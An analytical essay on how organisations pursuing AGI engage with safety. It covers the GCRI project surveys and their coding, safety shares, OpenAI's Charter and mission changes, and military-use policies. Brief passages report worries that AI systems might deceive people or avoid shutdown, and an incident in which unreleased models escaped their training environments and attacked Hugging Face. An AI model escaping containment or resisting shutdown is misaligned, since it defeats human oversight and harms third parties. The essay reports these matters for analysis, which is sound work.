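# How organisations pursuing artificial general intelligence engage with safety: goals, publications and governance

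## Which organisations aim at AGI, and what counts as engaging with safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to reason and act across a wide range of domains. Most AI is narrow. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do almost nothing else. Several organisations say they want to build AGI, including OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Since 2017, outside researchers have tried to find out how much attention such organisations pay to the harm their work could do.

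Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, point out that AGI can be general without being highly sophisticated, and that a system as capable as a human may think quite differently from one. (The survey was the second of two by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and found 72 active projects, compared with 45 in the 2017 edition.) Superintelligence is a stronger term, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Some theorists expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version does the same.

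AGI raises safety concerns because it is general. A system that can do scientific research, unlike a chess program, might let non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol where participants worried about this kind of misuse. They also worried about loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. A system that pursues a goal for a long time with little supervision might deceive people or avoid shutdown because that helps it reach the goal. Early adopters may also build up advantages in research and decision-making that others cannot match, which concentrates power. Competition makes these problems harder to solve. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that all developers are better off if all of them are careful, yet each can gain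 on its rivals by skimping on safety.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks that society is betting far too much on AGI being close. Whether he is right matters more for judging how much safety work is enough than for finding out how much exists.

### An aim that organisations declare for themselves

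There is no agreed test for AGI, and so none for whether an organisation is working on it. OpenAI has used two definitions: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, and "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. A system could meet the second without meeting the first. Shortly before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term". Days later the company's president, Greg Brockman, used the release to announce "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave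 a definition, a test or a threshold. Earlier in the year, Huang had said that an AI agent would qualify as AGI if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars, but added that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

An AGI developer is an organisation that says it aims to build AGI or superintelligence and does research towards that goal. Both parts of this definition are hard to apply in borderline cases.

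Researchers differ on whether to count a company that builds large general-purpose models but doesn't use the term "AGI". In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts what "AGI labs" should do. They mainly meant organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they also included Microsoft and Meta because these firms did similar research. Fitzgerald and colleagues had earlier been stricter. They excluded projects that worked only with deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the method behind today's chatbots) unless the projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because deep learning projects would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest. They also left out Robust AI, a company led by Marcus that wanted to make robots "genuinely autonomous", noting that it was not explicitly AGI.

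Under the strict rule, a company can leave the count by deleting a word from its website while its engineers carry on as before. The wider rule seems better for questions about harm, because a model's danger doesn't depend on what its maker calls it. The strict rule is still needed to hold organisations to what they say.

When a laboratory is part of a large firm, it is also unclear whose statements and resources to count. Fitzgerald and colleagues took the laboratory as the unit. They ignored the parent company's stated goals, and where a project mixed AGI with other work, they tried to estimate the size of only the AGI part. This is sensible for Google DeepMind's mission and papers, but it works badly for money and control, since a parent that owns a laboratory can set its budget and overrule its managers. But using the parent for everything produces silly numbers, such as safety researchers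 as a share of all Google employees.

Some organisations and projects claim to work on AGI but show no work on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed these in a separate appendix, outside the 72. One company, Cognitive Biotechnology, promised new medical treatments "using Artificial General Intelligence" in a business directory, but its website did not work. Others were hobby projects that their developers had tagged as AGI on GitHub, a site for sharing code, such as a program that plays checkers and a library for handling dates and times. They all fail the second half of the definition and are no cause for concern.

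Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is much harder to place. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", without the distraction of product cycles. Read literally, this means it will sell nothing until it has built one. By July 2026 it had no product and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). A month later, *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that SSI had published no research either, and that its website had long held little beyond a short mission statement and a recruitment link.

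SSI had published less than the author of the date library, but it had money and people. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives its reported funding as $8 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports more than 50 employees. Nvidia invested only after getting what the announcement called "rare access" to SSI's secret research, so an investor with a great deal at stake has looked at the work. SSI would probably also pass Fitzgerald and colleagues' test of activity, which required visible updates of some kind but not visible progress, because a project might do its research in private. SSI may not keep to its "one product" line, though. Globes reported in August 2026 that one of its investors expected a first language model within days, and selling such a model would depart from that line.

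SSI is an extreme case, but it is fairly common for new laboratories to have nothing on sale or no published code. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories, founded over two years, that had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had anything on sale, and only just over half had published code.

### Capability work and safety research

Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. One example is a pre-training run, the long first stage in which engineers train a new model on a huge body of data. Brockman has said that when OpenAI improves this stage, every later stage gets easier. Safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. One example is testing whether a model can manipulate people, so that the company can fix or restrict it before release.

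Some work serves both safety and capabilities, and researchers dispute which of it counts as safety research. SSI's stated strategy is to approach the two "in tandem". By contrast, Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, from their count of AGI projects because it did only safety research.

### What safety engagement is not

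Safety engagement is observable attention to the harms that AI could cause. An observer can measure it without knowing whether it does any good, so it is easy to mistake for evidence that it does.

An organisation can engage with safety without being safe. OpenAI was engaging with safety when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" where it lacked confidence in safety. Yet over the preceding summer, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of the closed environments in which they were training and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Altman called this a "legitimate AI safety accident and alignment failure", alignment being the effort to make a system's behaviour match what people intend. The accident does not show that OpenAI's safety work was a sham, although the work failed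 to prevent it. As Singh puts it, tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious problem remains. Conversely, a laboratory that has released nothing has harmed no customers, even if it gives safety little thought.

Engagement also differs from legal compliance, because a company can meet every rule in force and stop there. Schuett and colleagues drew up 50 practices for AGI developers as candidates for good practice, and hoped that regulators would find the list useful. If a legislature made one of them compulsory, such as an outside audit before release, companies that commissioned the audit would still be attending to harm, but the audit would no longer distinguish keen companies from reluctant ones.

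Of these, reputation is the easiest to confuse with engagement, because it often rests on second-hand accounts of the same evidence. SSI has "safe" in its name, and Globes reports that its founder broke with Altman over safety. Outsiders have almost nothing else to judge its safety work by, and Globes reports that experts are not at all certain the company has built a safer AI. Composite grades, which combine scores on many indicators into one mark, can also contribute to a company's reputation. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting work as safety progress when it mainly advances capabilities or has little effect on risk.

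### Where outsiders can look

An organisation's engagement with safety shows in its goals, publications, resources, decision structures, promises and policy positions. In each of these, the amount devoted to safety means little without a comparison to the organisation's capability work.

An organisation's safety share is the amount of its papers, staff, computing power or money devoted to safety, divided by a stated total of the same thing. If one laboratory publishes 40 safety papers in a year out of 80 papers in all, and a larger one publishes 60 out of 1,200, the larger laboratory adds more to the safety literature, but its safety share is 5%, compared with 50% for the smaller one. The share matters because capability work creates the new hazards, so a safety team that stays the same size while the capability staff doubles has fallen behind. Shares can also mislead, because they can rise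 without any extra safety work. If the smaller laboratory stopped publishing its 40 other papers to keep them from competitors, its safety share would rise to 100%.

Stated goals are the easiest evidence to look up and probably the weakest, because readers can't see the motive behind a mission statement. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements of purpose and found that few corporate projects named profit as a goal, though many presumably want it. It is more useful to ask whether an organisation's safety aim puts any condition on its capability aim. SSI says that it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead. This is a condition, but SSI gives outsiders no way to check whether safety is ahead.

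Publications include research papers and system cards, which are reports that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can count these and judge their quality. Schuett and colleagues include in their list that developers should publish the results of their risk assessments, unless this would reveal trade secrets or itself create a significant risk. So when a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is doing no safety work, hiding something or being careful.

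Figures would be the most useful evidence of the resources an organisation gives to safety, but they are mostly unavailable. Staff numbers are partly visible, and Fitzgerald and colleagues sometimes worked them out from LinkedIn profiles. Few outsiders can see how a company divides its computing power. Exame reports that Nvidia's deal should multiply SSI's capacity to train its systems by ten. It is unknown how much of that capacity will go to safety, and a company that works on safety and capabilities "in tandem" may have no separate figure to give. No respondent to Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed that "a significant fraction" of a developer's employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities, but the statement did not specify the fraction, which must have made it easier to agree with.

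Decision structures are the boards, committees, officers and legal forms that determine who can approve a project and who can stop it. Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Outsiders can often find out an organisation's legal form and the names of its directors, but these don't show how power works under pressure. For example, when Sutskever and others tried to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023, investors put him back, according to Globes. Comparisons of decision structures should cover who can launch a model, who can halt one, and whether the same people hold both powers.

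Companies make two main kinds of safety promise. A safety framework is a company's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to tests, safeguards and decisions. A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model under stated conditions. The value of either depends on how much capability work it would actually stop. The text of these promises is public, and sometimes the result is too. For example, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical" on its own scale and said that only selected defenders would get less restricted access to it. But outsiders cannot see the cases in which a condition was nearly met and managers decided that it had not been. Vague conditions make promises even harder to check. Pachocki said that OpenAI would not accept a loss of its ability to monitor its models "beyond a certain level", and a reader who does not know the level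 cannot tell when the company has passed it.

Support for a safety practice also does not show that an organisation has adopted it. When Schuett and colleagues asked selected experts how strongly they agreed with 50 practices, on a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AGI developers expressed more support (1.54 on average) than those from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36). The survey did not measure whether the respondents' employers followed the practices.

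Policy positions are what an organisation asks of governments. Testimony and open letters are public, while much lobbying happens in private. Governments also have limited information, and one option the Federation of American Scientists suggests is a trusted channel for developers to tell officials about emerging risks and incidents. A company's requests for safety measures need to be compared with its requests for things that would speed up its own work, such as lighter rules or easier access to power and chips. It also helps to ask whether a proposal would bind the company that makes it. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were less supportive of reporting to governments than of most other practices. Of 50 practices ranked by average agreement, registering large training runs with a state body came 43rd and notifying a state body before releasing a powerful model came 46th, although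 more respondents favoured each than opposed it.

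## The first counts of AGI projects, 2017 and 2020

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum tried to list every active AGI project in the world and record, among other things, what each one did about safety. Earlier surveys had compared only the technical designs of selected projects. Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where he repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy.

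The first counts of AGI projects, in 2017 and 2020, had a theoretical motivation. In a game-theoretic model of an AGI race that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, the risk rises when there are more competitors, when each more strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and when the competitors are closely matched.

### From public text to codes

According to GCRI, Baum searched 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists of projects for the first survey, and ran keyword searches. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had any visible update in the previous three years, so their 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs,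 which Uber had recently shut down.

Both surveys relied on openly published text: papers, project websites, news articles, LinkedIn pages. The researchers read this material and sorted each project into fixed categories, which social scientists call coding. They coded seven attributes: the type of institution, whether the project published its code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement on safety, and size. For safety there were four codes, which the 2020 report defines as follows:

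- **Active:** the project makes a dedicated effort to deal with AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it accepts that AGI raises safety issues but makes no dedicated effort to deal with them.
- **Dismissive:** it argues that people who worry about AGI safety are wrong or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** the researchers found too little public information to choose one of the other codes.

Each project got only one code, even if it fitted several. A project with dedicated safety efforts counted as active, even when its leaders also dismissed other people's worries. One that acknowledged some safety issues and dismissed others counted as moderate. A project counted as dismissive only if it dismissed the concerns, acknowledged no safety issues and had no dedicated safety efforts.

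The 2020 count included DeepMind because the company said it worked "from the premise that AI needs to be general". It classed DeepMind as a public corporation because Google had bought it in 2014, and entered "yes" for open source because DeepMind had put some code online. It coded military connections as "unspecified". Google had many American defence contracts, but they seemed unrelated to DeepMind. DeepMind researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but a "no" required a statement that the project did not work with militaries at all. The count listed the UK as the lead country, with Canada, France and the US as partners.

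The researchers coded DeepMind's goals as humanitarian only, which took some interpretation. DeepMind had written about "helping humanity tackle some of its greatest challenges", including climate change. Stopping climate change for the sake of ecosystems would be an "ecocentric" goal under the scheme, but DeepMind had referred to humanity. The researchers also noted that DeepMind was working with OpenAI on long-term AI safety, citing a joint project on training AI systems from human preferences, and coded this dedicated effort as "active". DeepMind easily passed the threshold of about 50 full-time staff for a "large" project.

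The safety code doesn't depend on how large a project's safety effort is compared with its capability work. A laboratory with two safety researchers and a thousand engineers would be coded as active, as would one with the opposite ratio. The surveys therefore show how many projects did something about safety, but not what share of any project's work went to safety.

### How reliable the codes are

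Fitzgerald and colleagues call their method "fundamentally interpretive", and some of their classifications are debatable. Susaro, a small company in New York, promised on its website that its systems would have "an unprecedented degree of safety", but its leader, Richard Loosemore, had also written that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was "logically incoherent". Under the rule for mixed cases, Susaro counts as active. Jovan Williams, the founder of Monad, argued on Quora that nobody needs to think about AGI safety if AGI is properly created. The researchers reasoned that "properly" must include "safely", and coded Monad as moderate. That seems generous, since "dismissive" would have fit at least as well.

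Other pairs of codes are hard to reconcile. Cognitive Science & Solutions was coded active because its slogan called its AI trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable, but Mauhn, a Belgian company whose motto promised a focus on "ethics and safety", was coded only moderate. FLOWERS, a French robotics group, was coded active because it had studied safety in human-robot interaction. One team in Microsoft's AI research group had paid extensive attention to safety, but the group was coded unspecified because that work concerned aircraft, not AGI. The introduction to the report's project entries gives moderate as the correct code for Leabra, an academic project that models the brain, but the entry itself gives active.

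The researchers do not report how often two people coding the projects separately would have agreed. But they published the evidence for nearly every code, with quotations and links, so anyone can recount the projects under different rules. This makes their counts easier to check than most later measures of safety engagement.

The counts of stated goals also measure how organisations like to describe themselves. Of the 72 projects counted in 2020, 38 gave humanitarian goals and 26 gave "intellectualist" ones, meaning that they wanted AGI for the sake of knowledge or as an achievement in itself. Five had transhumanist goals, such as benefiting advanced machines. Profit, ecosystems and animal welfare were each a goal of three projects, and 18 projects had no clear goal. Some projects stated several goals and were counted more than once. A brief statement was enough for the humanitarian code.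 Prome, a one-founder company, got it for writing "we want to push humanity forward" in a blog post, and the New York company Graphen got it for wanting to "make an impact in real life!" Only three of the 45 projects based at least partly in companies got the profit code. One was Curious AI, a Finnish firm that had advertised "immediate savings" to its customers. Graphen did not get the code because its talk of "enterprise-ready" products was not explicit enough.

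### A quarter or a half

The table gives the safety results for three lists of projects, all coded under the 2020 rules. The first column covers the 45 projects that Baum originally found. The second covers all 70 projects that the researchers knew by 2020 had already been running in 2017.

| Safety code | 2017, original list | 2017, updated list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
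| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Active, share of all projects | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Active, share of projects with a known stance | 68% | 52% | 53% |

In 2020, 18 of the 72 AGI projects, or 25%, were identified as active on safety. The researchers could identify a stance for only 34 projects, and the 18 make up 53% of those. Whether most projects were inactive therefore depends on how the other 38 are treated. The 25% figure counts them as inactive, while the 53% figure excludes them, which is reasonable only if they resemble the 34.

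Based on the data alone, the true share of projects with a safety effort could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 38 silent projects had one, to 78% (56 of 72), if all of them had one and kept it private. The lower end is much more plausible, since most projects that do safety work have little reason to hide it and some reason to publicise it. But that is a judgement about how organisations behave, which the survey can't confirm.

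The trend in the active share also depends on which 2017 list is used. The share fell from 29% to 25% between the original 2017 list and the 2020 one, but with the updated 2017 list it rose from 23% to 25%, an increase of two projects. The second comparison is the fair one, because most of the growth from 45 projects to 72 came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 had already been running in 2017. The new search methods found 26 of the 39, including 14 from Crunchbase and 11 from GitHub. With only the old methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues would have listed 46 projects, one more than Baum.

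Most of the newly found projects were also tiny, with 25 of the 39 having roughly five full-time staff or fewer. The researchers say the field itself changed little in those three years. Thirteen projects stopped and 15 started. Academic projects fell from 21 to 15, often because the professor in charge had retired or moved on to other work.

### Were companies more attentive than universities?

Baum reported in 2017 that academic projects tended to pursue knowledge, while corporate projects tended to say they would benefit humanity and were more likely to be active on safety. GCRI described academic projects as "especially absent on safety". In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues kept both groups and added a third, of small private companies with various goals and no safety activity. They concluded that academic projects had done relatively little about safety, and suggested that universities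 set up review boards for risky AI research.

The 2020 numbers support this only weakly. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) had active or moderate engagement with safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). When projects are grouped by goal, the figures are 11 of 20 for purely humanitarian projects (55%) and 4 of 11 for purely intellectualist ones (36%).

Recoding one project could reverse the first of these gaps. Patrick Hammer developed ANSNA at Temple University, where he was a research assistant to Pei Wang, whose own AGI project was coded as active. The researchers noted that Hammer might share Wang's views, but they had no statement from him, so they coded ANSNA as unspecified. If Hammer had written one blog post acknowledging the risks of AGI, the academic projects would have led by 46% to 45%.

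Chance could easily produce gaps of this size. If the 24 engaged projects were spread at random among the 55, regardless of institution type, the split would be at least this uneven about three times in four, by Fisher's exact test (a standard calculation for small tables). For goals, the figure is a little under half. Although the surveys aimed to cover every project rather than a sample, chance still matters for any conclusion about what universities or companies tend to do, and the coding also adds noise.

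The result also depends on how engagement is defined. If only active projects count, the academic ones lead, with 4 of 13 (31%) against 9 of 42 (21%). The same is true of the combinations of traits in the two clusters. Of the 26 at least partly corporate projects that stated humanitarian goals, 9 (35%) were active. Of the 12 at least partly academic projects that stated intellectual goals, 5 (42%) were active, well above the average for all projects. The corporate group leads, by 58% to 42%, only when moderate projects also count. All four dismissive projects belonged to private companies. One was Numenta's HTM, whose leader, Jeff Hawkins, had said that he did not see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity".

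The corporate lead in 2020 therefore came entirely from companies that acknowledged the problem but had no dedicated effort to deal with it. This may be partly because academics write papers, and a single paper on safety was enough for a project to count as active. The engaged academic projects were coded on the basis of such papers. Companies write websites instead, and a project whose website included a sentence about responsibility was usually coded "moderate".

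The survey did find a corporate cluster: DeepMind, OpenAI, the San Francisco robotics company Vicarious and the Czech company GoodAI were among the bigger projects, and all stated humanitarian goals and had some safety effort. But it does not establish that academics were less attentive to safety than companies. The case for that may have looked stronger in 2017, partly because Baum had overlooked a safety paper from the Leabra group and coded the group's engagement with safety as unspecified.

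### What the counts miss

Fitzgerald and colleagues concede that they may overstate neglect, since some projects may work on safety without saying so. Still, they call their data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect", and their summary chart groups projects that don't mention safety with those that dismiss it, labelling both "not engaged". Saying nothing about AGI safety is much stronger evidence of neglect for Microsoft's group, which brought together more than 100 researchers and had a large website, than for a hobbyist whose only publication is a page of code.

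The codes also cover only AGI safety. Cerenaut Research, an Australian company, was concerned about job losses, racial bias and misinformation, and objected that groups worried about distant catastrophes might distract the public from the harm AI was already doing. The researchers coded it as dismissive, which is accurate for AGI risk, but Cerenaut was more engaged than most of the listed projects if attention to any harm from AI counts.

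A bigger problem is that the count gives every project equal weight. Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions was one man's project on GitHub, and its registered company had dissolved in March 2020. Both it and DeepMind were active on safety, and each counts as one of the 18 active projects. The largest projects on the list had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Larger projects also seem more likely to be active on safety. Of the 30 small projects, 4 were active, compared with 7 of the 23 in the next size band and 7 of the 19 above that. Only four projects were large. DeepMind and OpenAI were active, while the researchers found no safety position for the Human Brain Project or Blue Brain, two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. A count weighted by staff would depend mostly on those four.

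Six of the projects running in 2017 had no public presence until later, and the researchers guess that the 2020 list is missing about as many. Military programmes might also be secret. The researchers searched only in English, which matters most for China, the lead country for just five projects in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that the Chinese government's big AI initiative was mainly about narrow AI. However, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interprets the government's 2017 plan as announcing that China intended to build AGI. CSET's researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in both Chinese and English. Most were about routine applications, but a significant body of work dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI, and the researchers concluded that China's ambition was genuine.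 Their study does not show how many Chinese projects the surveys missed, because it did not count projects, but it suggests that five is a poor guide to the amount of Chinese research.

The 2020 survey excluded deep-learning groups that did not say they were building AGI. This was defensible at the time, since experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, but of the survey's exclusions it is the hardest to defend today. The researchers left out Google Brain, for example, because it focused on narrow AI, although it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. They warned that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the landscape would look "substantially different" from the one they described.

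The largest AGI developers have since taken that route, and the field now centres on a few large companies rather than dozens of small projects. Anthropic, one of the three AGI developers that Schuett and colleagues named in 2023, is in neither GCRI survey because it was not founded until 2021. Funding has also grown. The largest investments on the 2020 list were about $1 billion each, including Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, while Safe Superintelligence alone has reportedly raised several billion.

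A list that counts Prome and OpenAI equally was already a rough guide to risk in 2020, and it would be a worse one now. Most of the 72 projects could start or stop working on safety with little effect on the systems people use. That is a good reason to study a few companies closely, as later grading schemes do, though doing so means missing small projects before they become large.

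## What the organisations say AGI is for

Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey could code a project as "humanitarian" on the basis of one line in a blog post. The largest developers' mission statements commit them to little more. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) gives OpenAI's mission as "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind aims to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and Anthropic's corporate purpose is similar but emphasises the long term. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that he wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence. The French company Mistral has talked of putting advanced AI in everyone's hands. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has presented AGI as a mystery to unravel, but neither aim specifies who would benefit.

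These short statements mention risk, if at all, with a word like "responsibly" or "safe". Only Safe Superintelligence rules anything out, since "one goal and one product" means it will not sell any other product first.

### Three tests of a stated goal

Outsiders can learn something about an organisation from its goal only if some developers would have to change their plans to adopt it. An informative goal rules out something specific, so an observer could catch the organisation breaking it. Keeping it requires the organisation to give something up, which discourages developers who don't mean it from copying it. The organisation also can't change it without outsiders noticing.

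It is hard to think of a product that OpenAI couldn't defend as something that "benefits all of humanity". The five principles Sam Altman published in April 2026 (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) add detail but few limits. Altman uses universal prosperity to explain why OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute" on relatively small revenue, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the whole list as also a justification for business decisions. The resilience principle comes closest to setting a limit. Under it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he doesn't say what would start such a period. Under adaptability, he reserves the right to change the principles but promises to be open about when, how and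 why.

### The promise to step aside

In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

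This clause forbids OpenAI from competing with a particular kind of rival, but its conditions are defined much less precisely than the action it requires. OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, and the two-year trigger is only an example. The clause also depends on the term "AGI", which Altman has called very poorly defined. If Greg Brockman was right to announce "the AGI era" when OpenAI released Astra, OpenAI reached AGI first and no rival can trigger the clause any more.

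Keeping the promise would be very expensive for OpenAI if the condition were ever met, because it would have to give up the race that its investors are funding. Until then, OpenAI does not have to do anything to keep it. OpenAI also argues in the Charter for staying in the race, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on how AGI affects society.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said three features of its structure gave it good incentives: the assist clause, a governing nonprofit that could override commercial interests, and a cap on shareholders' returns meant to stop it from pursuing unlimited profit. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit.

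OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter, which contains the assist clause, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, then insisted on the Charter, which a lawyer in the Delaware office called "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

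The agreement requires less of OpenAI than "renewed commitment" suggests. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI "will publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as setting out the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the mission in its "Delaware charter", which is its certificate of incorporation and a separate document from the Charter. So OpenAI apparently would not have to give notice before rewriting the Charter's paragraph about stepping aside, although an attorney general who had bargained for the Charter would probably object.

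Altman's April 2026 principles leave out the Charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The evidence doesn't establish this, because leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't withdraw it from the old one, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But in the post that set out the principles, Altman promised to be open about changes to them, and he didn't explain why the most demanding one was missing. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI whether it still stood by the commitment and what it had done to prepare to carry it out.

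The Charter therefore does reasonably well on the first test, but does well on the second only if someone triggers it. It does badly on the third because the words are still there, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company still means them.

### Changes to the mission statement

OpenAI has changed its mission statement more often than its Charter. The changes are recorded in its public tax filings, where American nonprofits must describe their mission each year. The tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024.

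In 2016, OpenAI aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for the good of "humanity as a whole", and described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. The promise of openness went in 2018. The words "as a whole" went in 2020. In 2021 OpenAI began to describe its mission as building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself, and deploying it responsibly, where it had previously wanted to help others build safe AI. It added the word "safely" in 2022. In the 2024 filing it deleted nearly everything, leaving only that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". (The headline of Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, has one more change than the five that Willison describes.)

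Press coverage focused mostly on the removal of "safely" from the mission statement. The 2024 tax filing was the first that didn't mention safety. But OpenAI had used almost the same one-sentence mission, also without "safely", in its 2018 Charter, where it followed the sentence with a promise to do the research needed to make AGI safe. The 2024 edit brought the tax form into line with wording OpenAI had used for years, so it is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind about safety that year.

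The other deletions seem more important because they removed claims that anyone could have checked, namely that OpenAI was openly sharing its plans and that it was free of the need to make money. The second claim had become hard to defend by 2024, when OpenAI had owned a for-profit subsidiary for five years and had taken more than $13 billion from Microsoft. The phrase about humanity, which can't be checked in this way, survived and was widened from "humanity" to "all of humanity". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) insisted that its charitable mission "has remained its North Star". That may well be true of the goal, but OpenAI has dropped the conditions attached to it.

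Outsiders could see all of this, but only after a delay. The 2024 form did not become public until November 2025. A scholar of nonprofits noticed while reading it that the word "safely" was missing, and wrote in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the change had gone largely unreported outside specialist outlets.

### Military work

A promise to benefit humanity is hard to apply to military work, which usually helps some people against others. Someone who thinks American military strength keeps the peace can argue that arming the United States benefits everyone, while others can use the same mission statement to argue against it. A specific ban on military work is much more informative than a general promise.

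Several companies have loosened their restrictions on military uses of AI. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI, and Meta made a similar case for the United States. This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since companies could cite a rival's progress to justify dropping any limit.

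Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon but barred its use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, defence officials demanded that the company remove both restrictions and make the model available for "all lawful purposes" (Fortune, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set a deadline of 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop working with the company, and Hegseth designated it a "supply-chain risk". Hvylya, drawing on an investigation by *The New Yorker*, notes that the government had historically reserved this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei.

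OpenAI was already talking to the Pentagon about replacing Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary looking for replacements, had contacted Altman at least two days earlier and later said that Altman "was willing to jump". Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position in principle. He also accepted that the government had reason to worry about a private company controlling important national security matters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Voices Support For Rival Anthropic’s Position On Military AI Safeguards* (2026). He told OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon would respect limits that Fortune describes as essentially the same as Anthropic's.

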